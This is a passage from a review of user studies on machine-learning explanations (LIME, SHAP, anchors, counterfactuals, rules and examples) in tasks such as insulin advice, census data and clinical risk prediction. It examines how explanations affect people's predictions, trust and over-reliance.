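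The forward test also depended on memory, because participants could not look back at the 16 explained examples while making their predictions. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people with a learning program and found the same order, with accuracies of 94 percent for LIME, 89 percent for anchors and 82 percent without explanations after 16 training examples. But the program received an explanation of each case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had withheld such explanations from people in the forward test because a LIME list practically gives away the answer.

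### Rules and examples for insulin doses

van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on people who imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. A fictitious system advised them whether to change their usual insulin dose, based on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol and hours of sleep. One group received contrastive rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. A third group got no explanation.

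In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that had decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor than those who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples made no measurable difference to how well people named the factor. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice.

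This null result is surprising because the system was simple. Six of its nine factors had a fixed threshold or condition, and the other three had no effect. Günther and colleagues proved that explanations can be uninformative for very complex models, but their proof does not explain this result. The task may have been too easy, since the group without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Participants who received explanations also said they found them hard to apply to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

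People who saw rules reported a better understanding of the system than people who saw no explanations. Across all 45 participants, however, the correlation between reported understanding and prediction accuracy was −0.007. A true correlation of up to about 0.3 could easily go undetected in a sample this small, but a strong one is unlikely.

A second experiment, with another 45 people, tested whether explanations improve decisions. The system's advice was now right only two-thirds of the time, and participants could learn this from feedback on 18 practice decisions. In the 30 test situations, both explanation groups followed the advice more often than the group without explanations, even when it was wrong. The effect was clear for examples but only just significant for rules, after the researchers excluded one person who followed the advice a third of the time.

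Decisions improved slightly in both explanation groups, but not significantly. As the earlier calculation showed, people can improve slightly just by agreeing more often with a system that is usually right.

### Data scientists who trust the chart

Expertise does not necessarily prevent over-trust. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use the SHAP software and a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read it without an explainer.

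The researchers interviewed 11 people at a large technology company as they worked with census data in which the researchers had planted problems. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One saw that being 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and decided this made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same corrupted data, so the agreement could not have revealed the fault.

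On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two people distrusted the tools and made little use of them. One had become sceptical of SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values.

A survey of 197 data scientists tested whether people would accept any chart they were shown. Half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This had no significant effect on people's confidence that the explanations were reasonable, but it lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content of the charts. This drop was greater for GAMs than for SHAP. People also read the GAM charts more accurately and with less mental effort than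 the SHAP charts.

The study therefore gives some support to using a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. It is weaker evidence that SHAP causes over-trust, because no group looked for the planted problems without either tool, and data scientists might have missed just as many on their own.

### Doctors and nurses

Recent comparisons of contribution lists with other forms of explanation have mostly involved clinicians. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors at an Italian hospital to assess predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission. For each patient, the doctors saw a SHAP list, a small decision tree fitted near the case, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities that makes its own prediction). The tree can be rewritten as if-then rules, much like LORE's.

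The doctors rated SHAP highest for being easy to understand and helpful for the decision. Infectious disease specialists preferred it for 72 percent of patients. Emergency medicine specialists preferred it for only 44 percent and the tree for 36 percent. One of them said the tree resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. Two doctors thought aloud while they worked, and both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP list and more than 30 on a tree. Students in the 2018 study instead worked faster with rules, but they were applying short rules to new cases, not reading a diagram as the doctors were.

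Half of the predictions that the doctors saw were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86 percent of all predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72 percent of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

Bergomi and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage such over-reliance. In their study, explanations did not stop doctors from accepting errors, but the design can't separate any effect of the explanations from other causes. The doctors gave their opinion only after seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the cases without explanations. The five correct predictions always came before the five wrong ones, which gave each doctor time to build up trust. The wrong cases were probably also the harder ones.

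*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared all three forms of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. A neural network used 55 measurements to estimate a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers explained its output with Anchors, a counterfactual method called CoMTE, and Integrated Gradients, which produces a contribution list from the network's gradients. Participants considered five artificial patients based on real records. After each explanation, they rated from −2 to +2 how far they agreed that it had increased their trust or understanding.

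| Average rating | Contributions | Counterfactual | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Better understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Participants rated the contribution lists highest on all three questions, but only by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. These leads were statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients and participants. When participants rated each form again at the end of the survey, the differences on these questions were no longer significant.

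Brown and colleagues also had one measure of behaviour. Before and after each explanation, participants ranked the five features they thought most important for the patient's risk. They changed an average of 0.81 places in the ranking after a contribution list, 0.68 after an anchor and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The contribution list had an advantage because it was itself a ranking of at least five features. It also included any feature that appeared in the anchor or the counterfactual. Every patient really was at high risk, so the study could not test whether clinicians would recognise a wrong prediction.

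Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of the 39 preferred a list of the top few features to a full list, and 32 of 38 wanted only the most important conditions of a rule. Nearly half wanted to see more than one form of explanation together. The study did not test whether a shorter list led to better judgements.

Counterfactuals have done better with medical images. The strongest evidence in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is an experiment with 118 people. Some saw an altered version of the image that would have received a different diagnosis, and others saw the original with parts highlighted by LIME or another method. The altered images scored significantly higher on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Highlighting shows only which parts of an image affected the diagnosis, while an altered image shows what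 would have changed it. A table of blood pressures and heart rates offers no such visual comparison, which may be why Brown and colleagues' study did not find the same advantage.

The same review describes two smaller experiments that measured accuracy. In one, ten participants saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis and made more accurate diagnoses than with a single prediction. In the other, 16 participants saw similar past cases and became more accurate, especially the specialists. The reviewers suggest that comparing alternatives makes people think more carefully. In the diabetes study, however, examples persuaded people to follow wrong advice, so the effect of examples probably depends on which ones people see and how much they already know.

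Doctors and patients may also want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. This fits the idea that counterfactuals suit the person affected by a decision, though satisfaction is the measure that has most often failed to match performance.

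### How closely the tasks resemble real use

No form of explanation did best in every experiment. Anchors did best when people could decline to answer and errors counted heavily, LIME did best on tabular data when people had to answer, and contribution lists did best when clinicians gave their opinions. The studies agree more that such opinions are weak evidence of how useful an explanation is. Neither Hase and Bansal nor van der Waa and colleagues found a reliable connection between how people felt about explanations and how well they performed. A bank that chose an explanation by surveying its customers could therefore pick one that they like but cannot use.

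Testing whether explanations help people predict a model's output for new cases is reasonable when the user is an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave. It is less relevant to a loan officer, who already has the output and has to decide whether to overrule it. The second diabetes experiment comes closer to the officer's task, because the advice was sometimes wrong and a control group received no explanations. But the participants were healthy volunteers using an invented system, and a wrong dose harmed nobody.

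These experiments resemble the situation of a refused applicant even less. Applicants read about one decision, have a strong interest in it and know facts about themselves that are missing from the bank's records. The counterfactual simulation test comes closest, since participants predict what would happen if one case changed. However, an algorithm chose the changes in Hase and Bansal's test, whereas a real applicant would think of changes they could make. None of these experiments tracked whether people who acted on an explanation obtained the loan, corrected an error in their records or successfully challenged the decision.
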